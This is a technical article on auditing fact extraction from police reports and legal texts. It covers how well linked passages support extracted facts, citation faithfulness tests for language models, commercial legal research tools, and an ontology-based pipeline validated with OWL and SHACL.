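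Repeated runs do not always agree closely. Piccioli and colleagues ran their system twice on 50 judgments, using settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. On the legal references for each issue, the two runs agreed with an F1 of 73%, compared with 97% for two human experts. For 7 of the 63 issues that both runs identified, they had no reference in common. An auditor therefore cannot rely on running the model again to reconstruct an old extraction, so the system has to store the original output.

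Clearer questions helped in a second experiment, in which Knap and colleagues took 200 descriptions of driving despite a ban and asked fixed questions with set categories or formats. Kappa between the model and the reference annotations exceeded 0.87 for eight of the eleven items. Additional traffic violations remained difficult, with a kappa of 0.08. The students also struggled with this item, and in 18 of their 21 disagreements one of them had recorded a violation that the other missed. They also differed over how to treat partially anonymised sentences, even when the answer was still there. Knap and colleagues asked for answers instead of marked passages in this experiment, and they report no passage accuracy for it. The high agreement is therefore not evidence that the model could have shown where each answer came from.

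### Facts that rest on silence

Some facts have no source passage because they are inferred from what the document leaves out. In the drink-driving study, an annotator may record the driver's licence status as "valid" because the description does not mention a missing or revoked licence. Most people who drive have a valid licence, and a court that found otherwise would probably say so. The revised instructions raised the model's value accuracy on this item from 0.282 to 0.655, but passage accuracy reached only 0.345.

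If the system requires a quotation for every value, the model will have to supply one here as well, perhaps "he drove a Skoda Felicia passenger car". This quotation will pass the verbatim check even though it contains nothing about a licence. Refusal of a breath test is easier to handle, because a reader can at least infer from a recorded reading that the driver took the test.

Knap and colleagues conclude that the instructions must state which inferences the system may make, and the record should state them too. For the licence, it could hold the value "valid", the label "inferred from silence", the rule that allowed the inference and a reference to the text that the system searched. The reference is needed because the sample consists of short descriptions taken from longer judgments. If a revoked licence were mentioned only in the court's reasons, the system would not have read about it,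 but an auditor who knew which text had been searched would know where else to look.

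## Testing whether the linked passage supports the fact

The three misleading facts from the burglary report, linked to S2, S3 and S4, pass the verbatim check. Someone still has to judge whether those sentences support the facts, and that judgment depends on how much of the report the person reads.

| Fact | Verdict on the linked sentence alone | Verdict on the whole narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Forced entry | Unsupported: S2 does not say which frame it means, and the frame only "appeared" splintered | Partly supported: S1 adds an open rear door, but nobody describes a break-in |
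| Suspect in a grey jacket | Partly supported: a neighbour said he saw a man in a grey jacket | Partly supported: nothing connects the man with the house |
| Stolen laptop | Supported: V reported the theft | Contradicted: V later said the laptop was at her office (S5) |

Context adds support for forced entry and removes it for the stolen laptop. A careful reader can spot the hedge in S2 and the reported speech in S3 from those sentences alone, but cannot tell from S4 that S5 exists. Support also depends on how the fact is worded. "V reported her laptop stolen" is still true after her phone call, but "somebody stole V's laptop" no longer has any support.

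### Attribution and entailment

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) introduced a standard for such judgments called *attributable to identified sources*. Generated text meets it if the source documents support the information in the text. A simple test is to put "according to the report" in front of the fact and check whether the resulting sentence is true. If the report says only that the door frame appeared splintered, "according to the report, somebody forced the door" is false.

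Annotators in that study could mark a text as uninterpretable, which is a useful option for database entries. Annotators can't judge whether a passage supports "entry = forced" until someone rewrites the entry as a sentence specifying the door and the night, and the way that person words the sentence influences the judgment.

The original standard allows only a yes or no answer. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes a later scheme, AttrScore, with four labels: attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory and non-attributable. The word "suspect" is extrapolatory because it goes beyond S3. The fact about the stolen laptop is contradictory when S5 is taken into account. The distinction helps an auditor, who might reword an extrapolatory fact but would have to withdraw a contradictory one.

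Automatic checks usually test for *entailment*. A passage *P* entails a fact *F* if a reader who accepts *P* would conclude that *F* is true or very likely:

Pr(*F* | *P*) ≥ *t*

Here *t* is a threshold close to 1. Readers can use background knowledge to judge a fact "very likely", so a fact may pass the test even if the passage doesn't state it. An experienced officer might put forced entry at 95% after reading about an open door and a splintered frame, although the report never mentions force. Some facts, like the valid licence in the Slovak verdicts, are also very likely whatever the passage contains. Pr(*F* | *P*) is therefore worth comparing with Pr(*F*), the probability without the passage. If the two are the same, the passage is no evidence for the fact.

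### Link recall and link precision

Two measures, adapted from citation recall and citation precision, summarise how well a set of links works. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the original measures for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer questions from retrieved documents.

Link recall = facts that their linked passages fully support / all facts

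Link precision = links whose passage contributes / all links

A linked passage contributes if all the linked passages together support the fact, and either this passage is enough on its own or the others are not enough without it.

| Fact | Links | Fully supported | Contributing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| V came home at 22:40 | S1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Forced entry | S1, S2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Laptop is at V's office | S4, S5 | Yes | 1 of 2 (S5) |
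| Laptop reported stolen, later accounted for | S4, S5 | Yes | 2 of 2 |

Link recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and link precision is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the system linked all five sentences to every fact, recall would stay at 0.75, but precision would fall to 4/20, or 0.20, and an auditor would have to reread the whole report to check each fact. Counting S1 and S2 as correct links because they partly support forced entry would raise precision in the table from 0.57 to 0.86, so figures for two systems are comparable only if both use the same rule for partial support.

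Neither measure detects the retraction. "Stolen laptop", linked to S4 alone, scores a perfect 1 on both because S4 supports it. A checker therefore also needs to search the rest of the narrative for anything that contradicts the fact. Neither measure detects omissions either, since both count only facts that the system extracted.

### How automatic verifiers work

A verifier usually turns the entry into a sentence, splits the sentence into smaller claims and scores each claim against the linked passages. The suspect entry might become four claims: a man was in the alley, he wore a grey jacket, a neighbour said he saw him, and the police suspect him of the burglary. S3 supports three of the four, which gives an average score of 0.75, but the unsupported claim is the one that could lead to an arrest. For a criminal record, it makes more sense to accept the entry only if every claim passes.

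*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) sets out strict rules of this kind. One model proposes a claim with quotations and another audits it. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so neither model can waive them. The code checks that each quotation is verbatim and discards any with fewer than two words or eight characters, so "laptop" alone would fail. The auditing model decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. It must confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. For a comparison of numbers, it must list each number with its quotation and the period it refers to.

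The medical study by Zhang and colleagues shows that quotations often pass a verbatim check but fail a support check. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support among the fourteen models, at 78.3%. Claims without full support usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, and quoted a recommendation that did not mention when to start. Less often, a model strengthened a recommendation, widened the group of patients or turned an association into a cause.

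Many of these claims were sound but poorly linked. When the researchers had a model search for the missing evidence in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. An extraction system could repair its links the same way. The search should also look for contrary passages, because a search for supporting passages alone would confirm the stolen laptop from S4.

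Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave all of these verdicts and was given only the question, the claim and its quotations. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its answers. Their kappa with the model was 0.858 and 0.810, against 0.853 with each other, so on this sample it was about as reliable as a second person. Two alternative verifiers agreed with it less on the full set, with kappas of 0.788 and 0.647, so a support rate depends partly on who or what judges it. A finer scale does not necessarily help. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), people and language models rated support from 1 to 5, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The researchers then merged the scale into no, partial and full support.

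Smaller entailment models can do far worse. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced dates and other numbers in retrieved passages with false ones and asked models the same questions again. Sometimes a model repeated the original number while citing a passage that now contained a different one. The paper then tested whether DeBERTa, a model trained to recognise entailment, could tell these answers from those that followed the passage. On 408 cited claims from one model, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.532. AUROC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

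When Abbas and colleagues tested support checks, the cited passage contained the model's number for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5% of the cited answers that followed the text. A plain search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that DeBERTa missed a visible mismatch, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that support checks, by their structure, cannot detect answers from memory. For times, dates and sums of money, a program should compare the figures directly.

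Police narratives contain more hedges and reported speech than medical guidelines, and a statement may be retracted pages later. Good agreement on guidelines therefore does not guarantee good agreement on witness statements, and a fair test would have to include cases like S5.

### Support without use

A passage can support a fact that the model did not take from it. A model might infer "forced entry" from the fact that the report concerns a burglary, then search for a sentence that fits and find S2. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. They call a citation *faithful* only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

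In a test of Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, a few words from a cited statement were copied into a different document and the question was asked again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 57% of cases if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% if it was a random one.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. The planted words caused the model to cite the passage containing them in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that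 summary instead.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the altered one, since it now contains the words. The test is therefore good evidence that models tend to cite passages with matching words, but weaker evidence that the answer came from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the cause. They ran each question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, swapped parts of the model's internal calculations between the runs and watched whether the citation appeared or vanished. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name occurred in the question and the document, and may run in parallel with the answer. The evidence covers one model and mostly simple questions. If extraction models behave similarly, a fact about the laptop could attract a link to any sentence that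 contains "laptop".

### Deleting or changing the passage

The *deletion test* removes the linked passage, runs the system again and checks whether the fact changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score the change as follows:

φ = 0.8 Δ*a* + 0.2 Δ*c*

Δ*a* is 1 minus the proportion of distinct words that the two answers share, and Δ*c* is the same for their citations. Suppose the full burglary report gives the answer "forced entry through rear door", citing S1 and S2, and the report without S2 gives "entry through open rear door", citing S1. The answers share four of six distinct words, so Δ*a* is 0.33. They share one of two citations, so Δ*c* is 0.5, and φ is about 0.37.

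That score is modest for a change that reverses the meaning. Even an identical answer would have scored 0.10, because the model cannot cite a sentence that is no longer there. For structured facts, comparing the stored values directly is better.

Faizan and Alharthi label a cited source "used" if its influence score φ reaches a threshold and a "hallucinated citation" if it does not. Uncited sources are labelled "uncited influential" or "low influence". In their worked example, one cited source had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. However, the threshold is normally the median score for the question, so about half of the sources count as influential by design. They did not run the test on their full set of 7,405 questions because a question with ten sources requires eleven runs.

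Answers can also vary between runs even when nothing is deleted. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) controls for this by rerunning the original prompts. In 1,303 tests that each removed one news article, changes in a model's forecast were only weakly correlated with changes in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The written reasoning was therefore a poor guide to which articles had changed the forecast.

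An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If the system still stores forced entry without S2, it may have ignored S2, or S1 may have been enough. Abbas and colleagues found that deleting single passages only weakly distinguished answers based on memory from answers based on the text, with AUROCs from 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Changing a value makes the passage conflict with the model's memory. With this method, they found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The rate depended on how far they moved the dates. With small changes, which they tested on two models, it was 4.6% and 8.5%.

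The first attempt roughly doubled the rates because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles, where a model could still read the true value. Anyone who tries this on a police report also has to change the time in the coded fields and supplementary reports.

For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2% of answers came from memory when the model could produce the value without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it could not. This suggests that the greater risk in a police file comes from details that are common to many cases. A model is unlikely to produce the time V came home from memory, but it may well produce a forced door, because burglars often force doors.

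Legal authorities are more familiar to models than private burglaries. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven models on the same case facts under different legal authorities, such as the right to private life and the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs, but on European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed between authorities in only 30.0% to 76.7% of cases. Some unchanged verdicts were surely right, because the same facts can breach both provisions or neither. Some changes were noise, since rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts on one pair of human rights provisions.

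### Commercial legal research tools

Customers of commercial products can rarely run such experiments, but they can check answers against the cited sources. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) for tools that their makers had advertised as largely or entirely free of hallucinations. They chose more than 200 legal questions in advance, put them to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand.

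The study judged correctness and grounding separately. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source that does not support it. It counted refusals and ungrounded answers, which lack a proper citation, as incomplete. The legal tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, but this rate includes false answers, so it does not measure bad links alone. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

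In a trial question before the main study, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion ruling in *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs*. *Casey* was a real judgment and did contain the rule, so a check limited to the cited source would pass the citation. The mistake is similar to citing S4 without S5.

These products have since changed, and later tests cover others. The benchmarking company Vals AI published its first comparison in February 2025, covering seven tasks, including data extraction. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), Lexis+ AI was withdrawn from the sections in that report. Vals AI then tested legal research in *VLAIR*, using answers to 200 US questions collected in July 2025. Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT were 78% to 81% accurate, and all scored higher than a group of lawyers working without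 generative AI.

The questions, products and scoring all differ from those in 2024, so the apparent progress since then is uncertain. Vendors chose to take part and could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI scored citations for "authoritativeness", meaning whether the sources were relevant and valid. The specialist products beat ChatGPT on this score by an average of six points, but it is not a misgrounding rate. ChatGPT earned partial credit for some answers it gave from its own knowledge after reporting that it could not find the judgment or law in question.

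### When faithfulness matters

For a single fact, the model's route to the answer is irrelevant if a competent person has checked the fact against the whole file and a witness statement supports it. The prosecutor can then rely on the statement, just as a detective's hunch does no harm once a witness has confirmed it.

A system that is accurate on the facts people have checked may be much less accurate on the rest. Suppose it stores "forced entry" for every burglary. In a district where 90% of burglaries involve force, it will be 90% accurate and will usually have a fitting sentence to quote. In a district of student flats where only 40% involve force, its accuracy will drop to 40%. A faithful system, which bases each fact on the linked passage, would not have this reason to fail, but the two could look equally good in the first district. Testing for faithfulness therefore helps predict errors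 in other places and in unusual cases.

Flagging individual unfaithful links is not yet practical. Abbas and colleagues calculate that flags are worthwhile only if the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is how many times worse it is to miss an unfaithful link than to flag a sound one. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, and their best result was 45%. If a miss is five times as bad, about 17% is enough, but reviewers then spend most of their time on sound links.

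Testing the system as a whole is easier. A police force can take reports with known answers, change "the frame appeared splintered" to "the frame was undamaged", and count how often the system still records forced entry.

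## Extracting and checking facts with a parser and an ontology

A program can also extract facts without a language model, by analysing the grammar of each sentence with a parser and applying written rules to the result. Because the program works through the narrative one sentence at a time, it can store the source sentence with each fact it derives, so there is no need to search for it later. *Ontology for Policing*, by staff of the Rochester Police Department in New York and researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes such a system. Its links are easy to follow, but its rules can add a forced entry that no sentence states, and its logical check misses some of the errors it is meant to catch.

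### From scanned pages to redacted text

The system processed 450 reports of property crime from 2014 to 2025: 236 larcenies, 138 burglaries, 38 robberies, 31 motor vehicle thefts and 7 cases of stolen property. The narratives average 237 words, and the shortest has 40. A program read the text from PDF files by OCR, removed headings and footers, converted the capitals to sentence case, and corrected typical misreadings, such as a vertical bar for the letter I.

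The program then used a name recogniser, search patterns and the coded fields to find names, addresses, dates of birth and vehicle details, which it replaced with placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]". It kept the officers' abbreviations V, S and W for victim, suspect and witness. A log for each report stores the position of every placeholder, but the paper describes no such log for OCR corrections. If the program misread a word, an auditor could trace the fact to the converted text but would need the scanned page to see the mistake.

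The 450 narratives contain 11,424 placeholders, roughly one for every nine words. Of these, 2,093 replaced dates, nearly five per report, which suggests that the program removed many dates other than dates of birth. Removing these dates protects privacy but also destroys evidence about the order of events.

### One sentence as a graph

The parser turns each sentence into a graph in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records who did what to whom. The paper's example is "The suspect broke the rear passenger window of the vehicle and stole a wallet." Its graph has two verbs:

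| Verb | Who did it (ARG0) | What it affected (ARG1) |
|---|---|---|
| break-01 | suspect | window |
| steal-01 | suspect | wallet |

The number after each verb identifies its sense in PropBank, a dictionary of verb senses and their roles. Both verbs link to the same node for the suspect, so the graph records that one person did both things. Further links connect the window to the vehicle and to the words "rear" and "passenger".

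The program then gives each verb an event type. It first uses VerbNet, which groups verbs with similar meanings, to find broad candidates such as theft, entry or breakage. WordNet, which arranges words from specific to general, then helps the program choose between them by classifying the verb's object. A wallet is property, so "steal" becomes a TheftEvent. A window is part of a structure or a vehicle, so "break" can become a ForcedEntryEvent or a PropertyDamageEvent. If a verb sense has no entry in VerbNet, the program looks up the plain verb in WordNet and records that it did so. A link called supportedBy connects the resulting facts to the sentence.

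A program may store a ForcedEntryEvent when the source sentence is only about a suspect breaking a vehicle's window. The suspect may have just reached in for a wallet, and whether that counts as forced entry depends on the definition. The link leads to the sentence about the window, so an auditor also has to know the typing rule to see why the program recorded an entry.

Grouping verbs by meaning has an advantage over keyword search. The burglary reports use a few verbs very often, among them "burglarize", "enter" and "break", and many others rarely. A search for a handful of words would miss many of the rare ones.

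Reported speech is harder for the system. S4 of the burglary report, "V reported her laptop stolen", contains two verbs, and the system treats each as a possible event. None of the published rules marks the theft as something V said, so it can enter the database as a separate event. The system builds a separate graph for S5, and the paper gives no rule for using a later sentence to withdraw an earlier event.

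All the later steps depend on the graph being right. The parser is a trained neural network, although the paper describes its approach as free of machine learning. It scores 83.7% on SMATCH, which measures how much a parser's graphs overlap with human-drawn ones. That figure comes from the parser's release, not from tests on police reports. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) warns that parser errors spread through a pipeline because parsing comes so early. The researchers in that study retrained two parsers on biomedical text, and clinical reviewers judged nine graphs from each. A third parser then did significantly better.

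It would also help to know which graphs may be wrong. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of this question for parsers whose inner workings are hidden from the user. It compares a parser's best few candidate graphs for the same sentence and treats wide differences between them as a sign of uncertainty. The Rochester system has no comparable measure.

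### The rules in symbols and words

The researchers wrote their ontology in OWL, a standard language for such rules. It has 71 classes, and the program added 152,902 statements about particular people, things and events. These are the rules that matter most for an audit:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TheftEvent ⊑ CrimeEvent ⊓ ∃hasStolenItem.Item | Every theft is a crime and has at least one stolen item |
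| TheftEvent ⊑ ∀hasStolenItem.Item | Anything recorded as stolen in a theft is an item |
| Event ⊑ ∃inCase.Case | Every event belongs to a case |
| Participation ⊑ ∃inEvent.Event | Every participation belongs to an event |
| ∃hasAgent.⊤ ⊑ Participation | Anything that has an agent is a participation |
| steal(*e*) ∧ agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ theme(*e*, *y*) ∧ owner(*y*, *z*) → take(*e*) ∧ agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ theme(*e*, *y*) ∧ ¬permission(*z*, *x*, *e*) | If *x* steals *y*, which belongs to *z*, then *x* takes *y* without *z*'s permission |
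| ForcedEntryEvent(*f*, *c*) ∧ TheftEvent(*t*, *c*) → Precedes(*f*, *t*) | If a case contains a forced entry and a theft, the entry came first |

Here ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ and ∧ mean "and", ∃ means "at least one", ∀ means "only", ¬ means "not" and ⊤ means "anything". A participation is a record that connects a person or thing to an event and gives their role in it. The stealing rule requires an owner, so it does not apply to the example sentence, which does not specify whose wallet it was.

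If the list of people in a case contains two unknown suspects, another rule makes the program store them as different individuals. OWL needs this instruction because it allows two names to refer to the same thing, as W3C points out in a note on use cases for data checking. The rule prevents the program from merging two strangers, but it can also record one person as two. If a second witness had seen a man running from V's street, that man might be the one in the grey jacket, but the database would hold two suspects.

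Before checking the rules, the program merges facts from the narrative with facts from the coded fields. The paper lists ForcedEntryEvent and TheftEvent among the facts that the fields can supply, so a case may include a forced entry that the narrative never mentions. The system records where it extracted each fact from. Without that record, an auditor might search the narrative for a fact that came from a coded field.

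### A theft with no stolen item

HermiT, a program that derives the logical consequences of an ontology, then applies the OWL rules. According to the paper, these rules reveal missing participants, wrongly typed entries and contradictory roles, but under the standard reading of OWL, a missing entry does not break any rule.

Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025), in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*, explain why. OWL makes the *open-world assumption*: the data may be incomplete, so a fact that is absent from the data may still be true. Suppose the program reads S5 correctly and removes the laptop from the list of stolen items, but keeps the theft it found in S4. The database now holds an event, theft1, with nothing stolen. HermiT does not report an error. From the rule that every theft has a stolen item, it follows that

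∃*y* (hasStolenItem(theft1, *y*) ∧ Item(*y*))

In words, something was stolen in theft1, but nobody has recorded what. This is a reasonable inference when a householder has not yet worked out what is missing. For V it is false, and it replaces the empty entry, the only clue that the record is wrong, with an unnamed stolen item.

Entries of the wrong type can go undetected in the same way. If the program recorded the alley as the stolen item, the second rule in the table would classify the alley as an item. HermiT would find a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that nothing can be both an item and a location, and the paper prints no such rule.

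A check for missing data needs the *closed-world assumption*, which treats whatever the database lacks as absent. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), another W3C standard, works this way. Its rules, called shapes, describe what a record must contain. A shape for thefts could read:

```
ex:TheftShape
    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:TheftEvent ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:hasStolenItem ;
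        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:class ex:Item ;
    ] .
```

The shape applies to every TheftEvent and requires at least one hasStolenItem entry, each of which must be an Item. By W3C's definition, a validator must report a result whenever the number of values is below the minimum. For theft1 the number is zero, so the report would contain these lines:

```
sh:conforms false ;
sh:resultSeverity sh:Violation ;
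sh:focusNode ex:theft1 ;
sh:resultPath ex:hasStolenItem ;
sh:sourceConstraintComponent sh:MinCountConstraintComponent
```

An auditor learns which event failed the check, which entry is missing and which kind of requirement the record violated. The last line of the shape would also flag the alley, because the data do not list it as an item.

The alarm does not show which correction is needed, because a theft without an item may mean that the program overlooked the item, that the officer never named it, or that there was no theft. In V's case somebody has to read S5 and withdraw the theft. An automatic repair could easily add an item instead. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), on a database of models used in materials science, describes a system in which a language model corrects the extracted data until there are no more SHACL violations. One gap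 it had to handle was a training run with no dataset named. A model asked to fill the gap in theft1 could take the laptop from S4, quote the sentence accurately and satisfy the shape, and the database would again list a stolen laptop.

Strict requirements can also produce many false alarms. The Rochester system stores the details of each event in a *frame*, a form with slots such as entry point and stolen items. The stolen-items slot is filled in only 22.8% of the frames where the paper considers it relevant. A shape requiring an item in each of these frames would flag the other 77.2%, while HermiT would flag none of them. Some of those gaps must be harmless, because a narrative may mention the same theft several times and list the items once. It would be better to merge such mentions first, or to require one item per case.

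Mismatched link names can also cause false errors. The published conversion from graph to ontology stores the wallet under hasPatient, but the theft rule uses hasStolenItem. Unless another step copies the wallet to hasStolenItem, the validator would report a missing item even for the sentence that names it.

A police force can also vary which facts must be recorded. In one of W3C's use cases, the ontology has a rule that every contract has an end date, but a shape requires a recorded end date only for bonds. Likewise, a force could keep the ontology's rule that every theft has a stolen item, but use a shape that requires a named item only once a case reaches the prosecutor.

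### Checking before or after inference

When both kinds of program are used, their order can change the result. If the inference step adds the unnamed item to theft1 before validation, the validator counts one stolen item and raises no alarm. Oudshoorn and colleagues give an example in which such an addition makes validation fail. A database states that John is a pet owner and has a hamster, and an ontology adds that every pet owner has a pet. Some inference methods then give John a second, unnamed pet, so a check that all his pets are hamsters fails. The researchers propose adding an unnamed thing only when no recorded thing meets the requirement. John would then have only his hamster, but theft1, which has no recorded item, would still receive an unnamed one.

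The simplest precaution is to check the extracted facts before any invented, unnamed placeholders enter the data. SHACL can also require a value to have its own name, which these placeholders lack.

Validating without any inference also causes errors. Suppose an ontology states that every hasStolenVehicle link is also a hasStolenItem link. A validator that ignores this statement would report a car theft as having no stolen item. In *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026) rewrite the shape to accept either link. Standard validators currently differ in how much they infer, with some considering only subclasses and others going further, but they all give the same answer on the rewritten shape. The method excludes rules that require an unnamed thing to exist, so a theft with no recorded stolen item still fails validation.

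A validator can also skip an instance of a subclass if the data does not declare the subclass relation. In W3C's example, a shape applies to persons, and the data set declares doctors to be persons but does not declare nephrologists to be doctors. The validator skips the nephrologist without reporting anything. Similarly, if a police system stored V's case as a LaptopTheftEvent and nobody had declared that type a kind of theft, the theft shape would not apply, and the report would read "conforms true".

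None of the published Rochester rules requires a source link, although the system has supportedBy for that purpose. An ordinary shape could require at least one supportedBy entry for every event and participation, since each is a separate record. A single statement such as "theft1 hasStolenItem laptop" is harder to cover because the current standard has no direct way to require information about a statement. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft of 28 August that may still change, would add one. Its sh:reificationRequired setting makes the validator report any statement that has no record attached, and sh:reifierShape sets out what the record must contain, which could be a sentence number. As with the verbatim check, a validator can establish that a link exists but not that the sentence supports the fact.

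### When a conflict changes the rules

The published algorithm resolves conflicts by revising the ontology and the rule templates. It does this while processing the reports one by one, so it may apply different rules to the 400th report than to the first. The paper does not state how many revisions the program made or how it chose them.

Revising a rule is the right response if the rule is bad, but it would be a mistake for V's laptop. Suppose a rule that owners do not hold their own stolen property exposes the conflict between S4 and S5. Either withdrawing the extracted fact of the theft or weakening the rule would remove the conflict, but weakening the rule would also let the same mistake pass unnoticed in every later report.

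To retrace a fact, an auditor needs the ontology and templates as they stood when the program processed the source report. The auditor also needs to know the order of the reports, because each one can change the rules for the next. Keeping only the latest version would make some old facts impossible to explain. Mixing versions would not work either, because W3C's draft treats a set of shapes as invalid if it combines two versions of the same collection.

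### How "kick" scores 0.919

The Rochester program gives each event a confidence score between 0 and 1. It first adds up points for the evidence:

*c*ᵣₐᵥᵥ = *b* + *g*ₗₑₓ + *g*ₛₜᵣᵤ𝒸ₜ − *p*

The base *b* is 0.55 for the main events of a crime, 0.50 for police actions, 0.30 for uncertain events and 0.12 for administrative context. The lexical term *g*ₗₑₓ is 0.25 if the program can trace the verb through PropBank, VerbNet and WordNet, and 0.10 if it must use the plain verb. The structural term adds 0.25 if the verb fits the event type and 0.15 if the object does. The penalty *p* is 0.35 for a negation in a main event and 0.12 for a word such as "appears" or "possibly", plus a small deduction for verbs with many senses.

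The program then limits the total to the range from 0 to 1 and combines it with *r*, a fixed value for the rule that chose the event type:

*c* = 0.7*r* + 0.3 × (limited total)

For a suspect who kicks a door, the total is 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 1.20, which the limit reduces to 1. The rule's value is 0.85, so the formula gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.895. The paper reports 0.919. Its worked example caps the total at 0.98 instead of 1, which gives 0.889, and then adds 0.03 because the rule is very specific. The printed formula includes neither the 0.98 cap nor the bonus, so readers can't reproduce the published score from the formula alone.

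The difference of 0.024 is small, but the formula has a more serious weakness. Here are its results for three variations on the same sentence, leaving out the deduction for verbs with many senses, as the paper's example does:

| Sentence | Total before the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect kicked the door | 1.20 | 0.895 |
| The suspect possibly kicked the door | 1.08 | 0.895 |
| The suspect did not kick the door | 0.85 | 0.850 |
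| The suspect possibly did not kick the door | 0.73 | 0.814 |

The hedge has no effect, because the total is still above 1 after the deduction. The negation lowers the score by less than 0.05. All four sentences stay above 0.80, the paper's threshold for high confidence. If the program treated "splintered" as a damage verb and "frame" as part of a structure, S2 ("The frame appeared splintered") would score as highly as a plain statement that somebody had broken the door.

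The researchers call the score an exploratory heuristic, not a learned probability. If 0.9 were a probability, about nine in ten events with that score would be correct. Nobody has counted how many are, and the researchers chose the points by judgement. The score mainly measures how well a verb and its object match an event type. It does not account for parser errors, or for whether the officer saw the event or heard of it from a neighbour. Turning the score into a probability would require checking a sample of events at each score level and recording what share were correct.

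### What the program found in 450 reports

The program extracted 6,686 events, and 54.1% of them scored at least 0.80. Given the scoring formula, this percentage reflects how many events matched a strong rule more than how many were correct. The program traced 93.7% of the events through all three dictionaries, which shows only that it recognised the verbs.

The program found an actor for 29.8% of events, an affected person or thing for 78.8%, and both for 23.4%, which leaves about 15% with neither. The researchers say actors were found less often because officers often describe what happened to an object without knowing who did it. For example, "The rear window was broken" names no actor. Without a reference annotation, though, it is impossible to tell how many actors the narratives omit and how many the program missed.

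The frames have similar gaps. The entry point is filled in 41.8% of relevant frames, the entry method in 33.4% and the tool in 2.6%. Few victims know what tool a burglar used, so the figure for tools may be close to how often the narratives mention one.

The program did worst at ordering events. It produced only 102 time links, so at least 348 of the 450 reports have none. A report contains about 15 events on average, and putting 15 events in a single sequence takes at least 14 links. The program derived 22 of the links from words in the text such as "then" and the other 80 (78.4%) from general rules. The links derived from rules need a label so that readers don't mistake them for the officer's account.

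Forced entry usually comes before theft, but a thief who enters through an open door may break a lock on the way out. In the burglary report, the rule would place a break-in before a theft, although nobody described a break-in and V withdrew the claim of theft. The rule for neighbouring sentences can also go wrong. As the paper describes it, if the second sentence contains "then", "after" or "before", the program treats the event in the first sentence as the earlier one. Given "V found the door open. Before that, she had heard a noise", it would put the noise after the discovery.

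### Five narratives and six reviewers

The researchers had no reference annotation for the 450 reports, so they tested the system with a short questionnaire. Six people read five redacted narratives, one for each type of crime, and answered nine questions about each. The researchers then compared the system's answers with the reviewers' majority answer, leaving out cases with no clear majority.

| Question | Narratives with a clear majority | Agreement with the system |
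|---|---|---|
| Which items were stolen? | 5 | 100% |
| Is there a time cue? | 5 | 100% |
| How did the incident first come to light? | 3 | 100% |
| Which participants does the narrative mention? | 2 | 100% |
| Is a vehicle involved? | 5 | 80% |
| Does the narrative clearly state a theft? | 5 | 80% |
| Did someone force entry? | 5 | 40% |
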